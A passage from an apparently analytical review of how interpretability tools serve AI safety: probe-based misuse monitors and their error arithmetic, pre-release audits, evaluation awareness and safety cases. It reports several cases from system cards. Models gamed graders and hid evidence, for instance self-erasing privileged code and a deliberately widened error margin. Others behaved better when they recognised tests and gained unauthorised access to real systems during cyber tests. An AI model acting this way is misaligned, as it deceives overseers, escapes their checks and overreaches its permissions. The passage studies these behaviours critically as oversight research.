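where each $v_h$ is a learned direction. Every direction contributes only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the result. The probe that the team selected for further experiments averages the scores within each window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest window. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 10 among nine scoring −1 gives an average of 0.1, whereas ten consecutive tokens scoring 10 give an average of 10. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a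 Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at solutions similar to MultiMax.

| Error on test data | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: short, legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
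| Missed: attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for the language model Flash, yet they write that this probe outperforms all the language models. Elsewhere they call the performance "comparable", which is fairer given the wide error bars. The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language models. But the language models were only prompted, and a classifier fine-tuned for the task might have done better.

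The best approach paired the two, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, and error was lowest when Flash judged about 8% of prompts. The error bars for most of these settings overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Kramár and colleagues write in their abstract that their findings "informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini". They later specify that these probes are against cyberattacks, and they thank a Google team for adding probes to production versions of Gemini. These statements establish that Google uses probes, but not which design it installed, what happens when a probe flags a prompt, or what "successful" means.

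Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available in October 2026. According to the software vendor Future AGI (2026), it adds real-time screening of the conversation for cyber and biological misuse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists training, safeguards that act while the model is running, and account enforcement as separate categories. Such screening could use a probe, a separate classifier or both, so neither description shows that Google carried its earlier probes over to Gemini 4.

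### What Anthropic has tested and what it has deployed

Anthropic uses probes in its constitutional classifiers, which are language models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic trains these models on artificial examples that follow a written set of rules. The original version was aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary from January 2026, reports that this version increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

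Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the replacement. A linear probe reads activations from every layer while Claude writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads both sides of the conversation. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

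If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65. The probe filters traffic and also carries more than half the weight in the final score for the conversations it passes on. The two are combined because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the pair did better than either alone. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used for this test, which slightly overstates the pair's performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

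The replacement costs about an eighth as much as the team's previous cascade, and the reported figures explain why. In that cascade, a small language model screened all traffic and passed on roughly 10% of it. This screening accounted for about 77% of the cost, and the probe eliminates nearly all of that. The probe also passes on only 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the remaining 23% of the cost to 0.23 × 5.5/10, or about 13% of the old total.

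The other improvements owe less to the probe. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a version of the older system for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the new system and five in 569,000 on the cascade without a probe. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 weaknesses on average, and by chance would turn up one or none almost half the time.

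Anthropic also argues that attackers can trick a model's final output much more easily than they can manipulate its internal representations. Google's results only partly support this. Its selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but twice as many attacks from automated red-teaming. Kramár and colleagues also say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

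It is less clear than Anthropic's summary suggests whether this system acted on live conversations. The company describes "one month of deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. In the paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call that month, December 2025, a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores live conversations without affecting them. But they also write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5". The safest reading is that the 0.05% figure comes from real traffic but doesn't show that the system refused anyone.

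Cyber misuse is a clearer case. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that it was deploying probes to flag potential misuse in real time, and Cyber Security News counted six new probes for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier. The probe's and classifier's verdicts together determine whether to block a conversation. If it is blocked, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. This fully meets the deployment test because the probe's output affects which model a person gets.

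The card also gives some idea of how these safeguards affect users. On ExploitBench, which tests building software exploits, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests ordinary command-line work, Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts and scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, which runs without those safeguards. These figures cover the whole safeguard system, so they don't isolate the probe's mistakes. Anthropic says it prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner. An operator that keeps a monitor on those terms shows that it tolerates the errors, but not that they are rare.

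### The arithmetic of a cheap monitor

If a text classifier adds 25% to the cost of running a model, using a probe that adds almost no cost to send it only 5% of requests cuts the added cost to 0.05 × 25% = 1.25%. Anthropic's estimate for its own system is similar, at about 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. But the combined system misses any harmful request that either stage misses. If the probe sends the classifier 95% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 90% of those, the two together catch 85.5%.

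The screening stage doesn't have to be a probe. OpenAI also screens in two tiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote its description of the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. That description fits an ordinary text classifier at least as well as one that reads activations, so OpenAI's first tier can't count as a deployment of interpretability.

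Rare harms create a problem that no cascade fully removes. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Write $\pi$ for the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ for the share of those that the monitor catches, and $\varphi$ for the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\varphi} = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.9}{0.00001 \times 0.9 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.9\%$$

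In ten million requests, the probe catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 10,000 others. For half of its flags to be real, it would need a false-alarm rate of about nine in a million. Adding a classifier that confirms 90% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false alarms would leave 81 real cases and 100 false ones, raising the share of flags that are real from under 1% to about 45%. This assumes the classifier is no more likely than usual to make mistakes on requests that the probe misjudged.

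The same calculation applies to Anthropic's 0.05%. If one in 100,000 requests were harmful, at most 2% of the monitor's refusals would be correct, even if it caught every harmful request. The true rate of harmful requests could be much higher or lower, and a monitor that stops 90 out of 100 of them may be worth having despite its false alarms. But the response to a flag has to reflect how likely the flag is to be right. When the user has probably done nothing wrong, it is tolerable to hand the conversation to a weaker model, but not to close their account because of one flag.

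### Use and benefit

A company may install a probe because it saves money. To count as a safety benefit, the probe has to prevent harm that would otherwise have happened. Over $N$ requests, the expected number of harms prevented is roughly

$$N\,\pi\,(r_1 - r_0)\,q$$

where $r_1$ is the share of harmful requests stopped with the probe in place, $r_0$ is the share stopped without it, and $q$ is the chance that a stopped request would otherwise have led to harm. Take the ten million requests above, and suppose that the model's own training already stops 60 of the 100 harmful ones. The monitor raises this to 90. If one in a thousand of the extra 30 would have led to harm, the monitor prevents 0.03 harms. The figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on quantities that are hard to observe.

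Google and Anthropic emphasise error rates, costs and red-teaming results, which help to estimate $r_1$. A count of refusals would not give $q$, because some of the people refused had no harmful purpose and others could turn to another model or a library. The count would also miss anyone who was deterred from making a request.

The value of $r_0$ depends on what the company would do without probes. If it would run a text classifier that catches just as much, the difference is zero and the probe only saves money. The best argument for a safety benefit is that lower costs let the company protect more traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that cost and refusals limited where Anthropic could use its original classifiers. But their cascade without a probe had already cut the cost of the older system by 72%, so even without probes, Anthropic might have been able to afford to protect much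 of the traffic they now cover.

### A steering safeguard that lasted two days

Probes only read activations, but a safeguard that Anthropic announced in June 2026 might also change them. When someone asked Fable 5 for help developing frontier language models, such as with their training systems, the safeguard would make the model less effective without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which lists "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". These are only examples, so it is unclear whether Anthropic ever used steering vectors, although it later confirmed that the launched version altered the model's capabilities during use.

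Anthropic justified the safeguard on safety grounds, saying it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. But its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, so the safeguard also served its commercial interests. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, thezvi thought the motives were probably mixed but legitimate, and called the secrecy a serious mistake. Users who knew that Claude might be holding back would suspect it whenever an answer looked odd, so the distrust could spread far beyond the 0.03%. Fortune (2026) reported that critics also felt a tool should either do what someone asks or say that it won't.

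Anthropic argued that people can test a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be broader than a hidden one and blocks more harmless requests. Within 48 hours, the company called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement to Wired that Willison also quotes. It kept the restriction but made it visible. Requests that trigger it now go to an Opus model or, in some uses of the API, get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic gave up the hidden version because users objected to the secrecy, and did not say that the method had failed.

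If steering vectors did run, their purpose was unusual: to reduce the quality of the model's answers, which is normally the main objection to steering. They therefore didn't need to match a good prompt at producing useful answers, but they did need to avoid side effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, and that the launched version did not increase signs of distress. A record of use can't settle whether the safeguard was a safety measure, because that depends on whether one thinks it reduced risk by slowing rival developers or sees it as protection of a market.

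The top-down tradition passes the deployment test because its probes screen for cyber misuse in Gemini and Claude, though the published results don't show how much harm the probes have prevented. On this evidence, the bottom-up tradition has not passed. None of the deployed monitors described here relies on an SAE or a circuit, although researchers have used SAE features to monitor models during training.

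## Reports from audits before release

Unlike auditing games, audits of real models have no known answers. Most public evidence about these audits comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran before releasing it. Like case reports in medicine, system cards describe a single case in detail, sometimes word by word, and the people who did the work choose which episodes to include. A card can establish that something happened. Showing what interpretability tools contributed would also require a second team to examine the same model for just as long without them, and system cards usually have no such comparison. Their controls for single experiments, such as steering with random vectors, test whether a particular vector matters, not whether the auditors needed it. All the cards discussed here come from Anthropic, which built both the models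 and most of the tools and has a commercial interest in how both appear.

The cases are easier to compare if their outcomes are ranked by consequence, in four levels. The lowest is confirmation, where white-box work supports something that auditors already knew from the model's behaviour. The second is the discovery of a problem they had not noticed, the third is a fix that follows from the finding, and the highest is a changed decision about release. Careful work can therefore rank below a lucky observation.

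### Why evaluation awareness spoils a test

Much of the white-box work in these cards concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic calls this awareness verbalized if the model mentions it in its answer or written reasoning, and unverbalized if only white-box tools detect it.

Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of test scenarios as tests. It misbehaves in a share $m_1$ of those, and in a share $m_0$ of the scenarios it takes to be real. The test then reports a misbehaviour rate of

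$$m_{\text{test}} = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0$$

If real requests never look like tests, the model misbehaves at the rate $m_0$ in use, and the test understates that rate by

$$m_0 - m_{\text{test}} = a\,(m_0 - m_1)$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises one test scenario in ten, the measured misbehaviour rate is 9%. If it recognises nine in ten, the measured rate is 1%, although the model is just as dangerous. This error disappears if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, however good it is at spotting tests.

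Transcripts show that a model is aware of being tested only if the model mentions it. Auditors can discard the transcripts that mention a test and score the rest, but the score is still too low if the model silently recognised a test in some of those. Auditors can use white-box methods to detect these silent cases. They can also use them to suppress the awareness and observe what the model does without it, which gives an estimate of $m_0$. This estimate matters more as $a$ grows, because fewer of the ordinary test results then reflect how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

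### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried both approaches on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. As training progressed, the model increasingly wrote that a scenario looked like a test. To see what had changed inside the model, researchers ran an SAE on an early snapshot and on the final version, then ranked the SAE's features by how much their activity had grown. Several of the ten features that grew most on misalignment tests related to fake or fictional content.

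The clearest case came from 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that give the model a tempting chance to do wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The entry whose activity had grown most on these scenarios responded to false statements and made-up terms, and the researchers labelled it "fake or suspicious content". They measured its activity only on the prompts, so the growth could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about tests. Little had changed on ordinary documents.

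Another comparison needed no activations. It exaggerates whatever distinguishes the new model from an older one:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\ell$ stands for the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. If the new model gives a token a score of 3 and the old one gives it 2, setting $\alpha$ to 1 raises the score to 4. The amplified model mentioned testing more often, and often earlier in its answers, so a method that uses only output scores supported the same conclusion as the SAE. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that Sonnet 4.5, when asked, was not especially good at recognising tests compared with earlier models. Anthropic suggests that the ability may have been there since early in this stage of training, and that further training made it more prominent.

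The researchers then subtracted each of 14 vectors from the activations at every token. Ten were SAE entries. The other four came from pairs of short prompts, for example a prompt announcing a fictional scenario paired with one announcing a real scenario.

| Test set | Mentioned testing | Misbehaved, no steering | Misbehaved, most effective vector | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
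| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The often-quoted rise from 0% to roughly 8% is therefore the largest of 14 results on one test set. Most of the other vectors produced misbehaviour rates between 1% and 5%, or no misbehaviour. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE entries. This also made the model mention testing less often, though by a smaller amount, and produced no misbehaviour in about 1,000 responses. It is therefore unlikely that any change of similar strength would have caused the misbehaviour. But the researchers gave the random entries the same length as the chosen SAE entries and did not standardise the lengths of the four prompt-based vectors, so the control is weaker evidence about those.

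The 8% figure is also a poor estimate of $m_0$, because the vector may have done more than remove the model's awareness. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without any of the written deliberation that usually comes before misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model perform every action on offer, or may have damaged its reasoning. A vector could also mix test recognition with a tendency to behave ethically. The researchers think this is less likely, because neither the prompts nor the SAE entries refer to good or bad conduct, but they can't rule it out.

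Longer conversations with an automated auditor gave similar results. With the "fake or suspicious content" entry suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was violating the policy. Most of the added misbehaviour was complying with harmful instructions or going along with leading scenarios, and little of it suggested that the model had aims of its own. An earlier snapshot reacted more strongly than the final model and, under some vectors, misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4, which the final model never did. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over its predecessors. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also cautions against reading the results as proof of a secretly misaligned model.

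On the ladder, this result is confirmation and arguably part discovery. The model already mentioned tests in most honeypots. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester that took no part in the steering work, could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained some of the low deception rates it had measured. The steering added a rough estimate of the effect's size, and evidence that awareness mattered even where the model hadn't mentioned it. Anthropic hoped that such experiments would lead to better tests, and it released the model without removing this awareness.

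### Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Auditors could see this without special tools, but they needed to find out why it happened. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate the model's activations into text. In one transcript that mentions vodka, the NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the explanations from five transcripts, each with a different language, and found mentions of the answer's language well before the model started writing in it.

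The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the user not being a native English speaker, so the team looked at the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs can do well only by inferring the prompt's original language from hints in the English text, so the diagnosis fits the behaviour well.

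This counts as a discovery because the auditors knew the symptom but did not know about the faulty data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the NLA with finding the fault. The missing control arm matters a lot here because a program that compares the language of each prompt with the language of its response would also have found the bad pairs, if somebody had thought to run it. In an experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, older Claude models often guessed the cause of odd behaviour from a description alone, which suggests that somebody might well have thought of it.

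In this and their other case studies, the team checked hypotheses from the NLA by steering the model, inspecting training data or drawing attribution graphs, which trace the circuits behind a particular output. These audits used circuit analysis only for this kind of corroboration.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview in training

Anthropic published a much wider white-box investigation in April 2026, in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of it concerns early versions of the model. One part resembles routine monitoring more than research. The researchers listed concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading). They used contrasting pairs of texts to find SAE entries for each concept, then periodically ran samples of training transcripts through the SAE. The method starts from named concepts, as top-down work does, but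 finds them in a dictionary that bottom-up work produced.

The pipeline flagged a transcript if an entry's highest activity exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. If the training transcripts resemble that set, each entry flags about 1% of them even when nothing is wrong, so the flags needed further checking. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the pipeline dropped groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

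In one flagged episode, the model needed to delete files for its task, but a bug had left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and an entry for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The answer was valid, so a check of the result alone would have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. In another flagged episode, the model searched the file system until it found the grading criteria, while an entry for strategic manipulation was active.

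Anthropic writes that it sometimes mitigated training problems that this pipeline revealed. That supports classifying the result as a fix, the highest outcome in any of these cases, though the company does not specify which problems or how much the changes helped. It never trained the model directly on the entries' activity. Doing so could have taught the model to keep the entries inactive without changing its behavior.

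The card also describes two cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have. It designed the code to erase itself afterwards and added a comment saying that this would keep later file comparisons clean. As it wrote the cleanup commands, entries for strategic manipulation became active, and the activation verbalizer (the half of an NLA that writes the explanations) described a "cleanup to avoid detection". In the other, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error so that nobody would suspect. No worrying entries were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident,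 but entries for cheating became active once the answer appeared.

White-box evidence added more to the configuration-file case because it contradicted an innocent explanation that a reviewer might have accepted. Even in that case, the model had called its own plan "sneaky". In the database case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone who read the transcript would have caught the concealment. Anthropic doesn't credit its tools with finding either session, so the safest grade for both is confirmation. Anthropic has not seen the behaviour in the final model.

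### Where features misled or failed

An active feature may not show the intent that its label suggests. In another episode, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then left a gap in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active as it wrote this, but the verbalizer described the model as regarding the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic suggests that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. That may be correct, and if so, the features that were active during the cover-ups are also not enough to show that the model believed it was doing something wrong.

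While looking for login credentials that it needed, the model had searched the memory of another running program, and an entry for "unsafe and risky code" had been active. Surprisingly, both subtracting and amplifying this entry reduced the behaviour. With the entry subtracted, the model never considered searching memory and went about the task by ordinary means. With the entry amplified, it often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate amount of amplification made misbehaviour more common and a larger amount made it rarer.

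Anthropic thinks such entries carry both the idea of the forbidden act and a sense that it is bad, so weak steering brings up the idea of the act while strong steering triggers refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" entry are all negative and intense, which supports this view, though even the closest have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 (1 would mean the same direction). Whatever the explanation, the finding suggests that steering experiments in general, including those on evaluation awareness, may give different results at different strengths.

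The effects of emotion vectors were just as counterintuitive. Researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and let the model continue from there. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more frequent because the model deliberated less. Adding vectors for frustration or paranoia made it stop and think more. Even when no vectors were added, positive emotion vectors tended to be more active before a destructive action than before a decision to pause and think.

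The white-box tools were least useful for explaining where the bad behaviours came from. The researchers compared the finished model with the version before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions had increased most, while concealment and destructive actions had become slightly less common. The researchers could not trace these changes to particular SAE entries. An entry's effect on behaviour often changed during training, and the entries whose activity had shifted were not clearly the ones that affected behaviour in steering experiments.

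The researchers used plain text search to check the training data for key phrases and commands from the misbehaviour, and found examples that had rewarded very similar conduct. Anthropic infers that at least some of these habits came from specific examples and not from a general change inside the model. Text search was also the strongest rival to interpretability tools in the reward-model auditing game, so in both cases a developer with access to its own data had a good alternative to looking inside the model.

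### Awareness that Mythos Preview did not mention

To measure unverbalized awareness, the researchers first removed audit transcripts whose set-up mentioned testing. They ran the verbalizer on the token just before each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming answer, and graded the explanations for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They found no signs in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%. In most of the clear cases, the model's own text showed no sign of this awareness. The rate was higher when counted by conversation, with about 29% containing some unverbalized awareness.

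For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from Anthropic employees' coding sessions and found signs in seven, or 0.3%. The rate in the audits was much higher, but the audits differ from ordinary programming in their stakes as well as in being artificial. Many audit scenarios involve a threatened shutdown or the discovery of a crime, and Anthropic concedes that the verbalizer might raise more false alarms in real conversations with similarly high stakes.

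Nobody can check the readings directly against what the model recognised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer indirect support for them, since their NLAs detect awareness more often in tests than in real use, and less often after researchers rewrite the tests to be more realistic. On Mythos Preview, however, a probe made from a difference of averages was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so at least one of the two must be a poor measure, and possibly both are.

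In another experiment, on an earlier version of the model, the researchers subtracted vectors for test awareness, for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed. As a control, they made random vectors in a similar way from pairs of sentences with no relevant meaning, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. This improved on the control used for Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing awareness made the model moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The researchers had therefore used white-box methods to find awareness that was not visible in the transcripts, and to show that it had a modest effect on behavior.

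The verbalizer also picked up unstated thoughts about grading. The model was told to complete a task without macros but used them anyway, and it defined an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The verbalizer's explanations described this as a trick to fool an automated checker, a motive the model never wrote down. In a similar episode, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken. There, the SAE had a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none that represented a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE was too small. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning influenced the model's actions. A human reviewer might also have found the variable suspicious without any help.

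### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Later cards contain similar findings at higher rates. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated that it was aware of crossing a line. The evidence from the internals counts as confirmation, since the actions were visible. The model also showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

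Some evaluation awareness is easy to see without white-box tools. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of a web-search benchmark in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, behaviour that leaves plain traces in a transcript. Awareness is harder to detect when a model recognises a test and only behaves a little better.

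Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, together with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. For the Mythos 5.2 card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, because that figure counts turns and doesn't require a link to any choice.

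The figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Awareness might lead the model to refuse to commit fraud, or just to add a sentence of caution. In terms of the formula, Anthropic reported something close to $a$ but did not report $m_0 - m_1$, and the error in a test depends on both.

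An inexpensive black-box experiment shows how much the missing number can matter. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a coding environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. Suppose each model recognised ordinary tests as often as the white-box scores suggest, 43% of the time for Fable 5.2 and 35% for Fable 5.1, and reacted as it did to the added line. An ordinary test would then understate cheating by about 12 percentage points for Fable 5.2 (0.43 × 27) and 1.4 points for Fable 5.1 (0.35 × 4). The errors would differ this much even though the two models' awareness scores are fairly close.

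That calculation is only an illustration. It uses awareness scores from a different set of scenarios, and peralice chose the added line because it was the most "telling" prompt change in an earlier post, and called the results very tentative. A model may also react differently to being told about a test than to working it out itself. But the experiment estimates the effect of awareness without touching the activations, which weakens the claim that only white-box methods can do so. This approach stops working once a model already treats nearly every scenario as a test, because the added line then gives it no new information. Auditors then have to suppress the awareness inside the model, build far more realistic tests, or observe the model in actual use.

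Outsiders can run peralice's experiment but not Anthropic's. Before release, the independent evaluator METR (2026) assessed how far Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. It had API access and some information from Anthropic, but an ordinary API does not expose activations. Readers therefore have to rely largely on the developer's own account of the white-box results.

### Release decisions

None of these documents shows that white-box evidence changed a decision about release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but it attributes this largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which it measured by having the model attempt those tasks. An audit can also influence a release by reassuring a developer who would otherwise have delayed. A case report can't show this, because the model is released on schedule whether the audit reassured the developer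 or had no effect.

Incidents prompted the clearest change in Anthropic's view of misalignment. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5 in September.

Searches of ordinary transcripts had found several of those incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, and the fourth turned up among transcripts involving internet access that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude read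 the 9.2 million matches, and found nothing else as serious.

AISI reported another case in August. It had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Two months earlier, the Mythos 5 card had reported reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals and white-box evidence that the model represented them as transgressions. The audit had therefore identified this kind of behaviour, but the risk rating changed only after real incidents.

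Outsiders can't easily tell how much the white-box findings affect such ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 but complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides on "vibes".

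Top-down interpretability passes the audit test because contrastive steering vectors changed how Anthropic interpreted Sonnet 4.5's alignment scores. Bottom-up interpretability passes more narrowly. SAE features exposed training problems that Anthropic then mitigated, but circuit analysis has only helped corroborate what other tools found.

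## Interpretability as evidence in safety cases

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where an operator has to persuade a regulator that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a model will not sabotage safety research while its developer uses it internally. An argument divides that claim into smaller ones that would together establish it, and evidence such as test results, logs or expert judgement supports each smaller claim. The format is meant to make it easy for critics to find and challenge both the evidence and the step from the evidence to the claim.

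For harm that a model might cause on purpose, the argument often multiplies the chances of several things going wrong together:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{goal}) \times P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{goal, hidden})$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous goal, a 10% chance that it could then hide the goal from testers, and a 20% chance that safeguards would then fail to stop the model. The chance of all three is 0.1%.

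Interpretability could be the main support for one of these numbers, if a scan of the model's internals were the only reason to believe the 5%. It could be one of several lines of evidence, so that losing it would raise the 5% to perhaps 7%. It could also check another line of evidence. If the 10% comes from tests in which the model failed to hide things, white-box methods can help show whether the model recognised the tests and held back. If it did, the true figure might be 50%, making the risk five times higher. A reader can find out which role the evidence plays in a real document by deleting it and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

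### From sketches to risk reports

Researchers began adapting safety cases to advanced AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments by what they would establish: that a model can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. That November, Anthropic published sketches of three hypothetical safety cases for models more dangerous than any it had then released. One relied on mechanistic interpretability, another on controls designed to work even if the model is hostile, and the third on an analysis of what training had rewarded.

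None of Anthropic's risk reports since then uses interpretability as its main support. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, came to require an "affirmative case" for any model that passed a certain threshold for automating AI research. This case had to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though it admitted that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on sabotage risk even though the requirement did not apply. Later that month, it rewrote the policy around Risk Reports covering all its deployed models.

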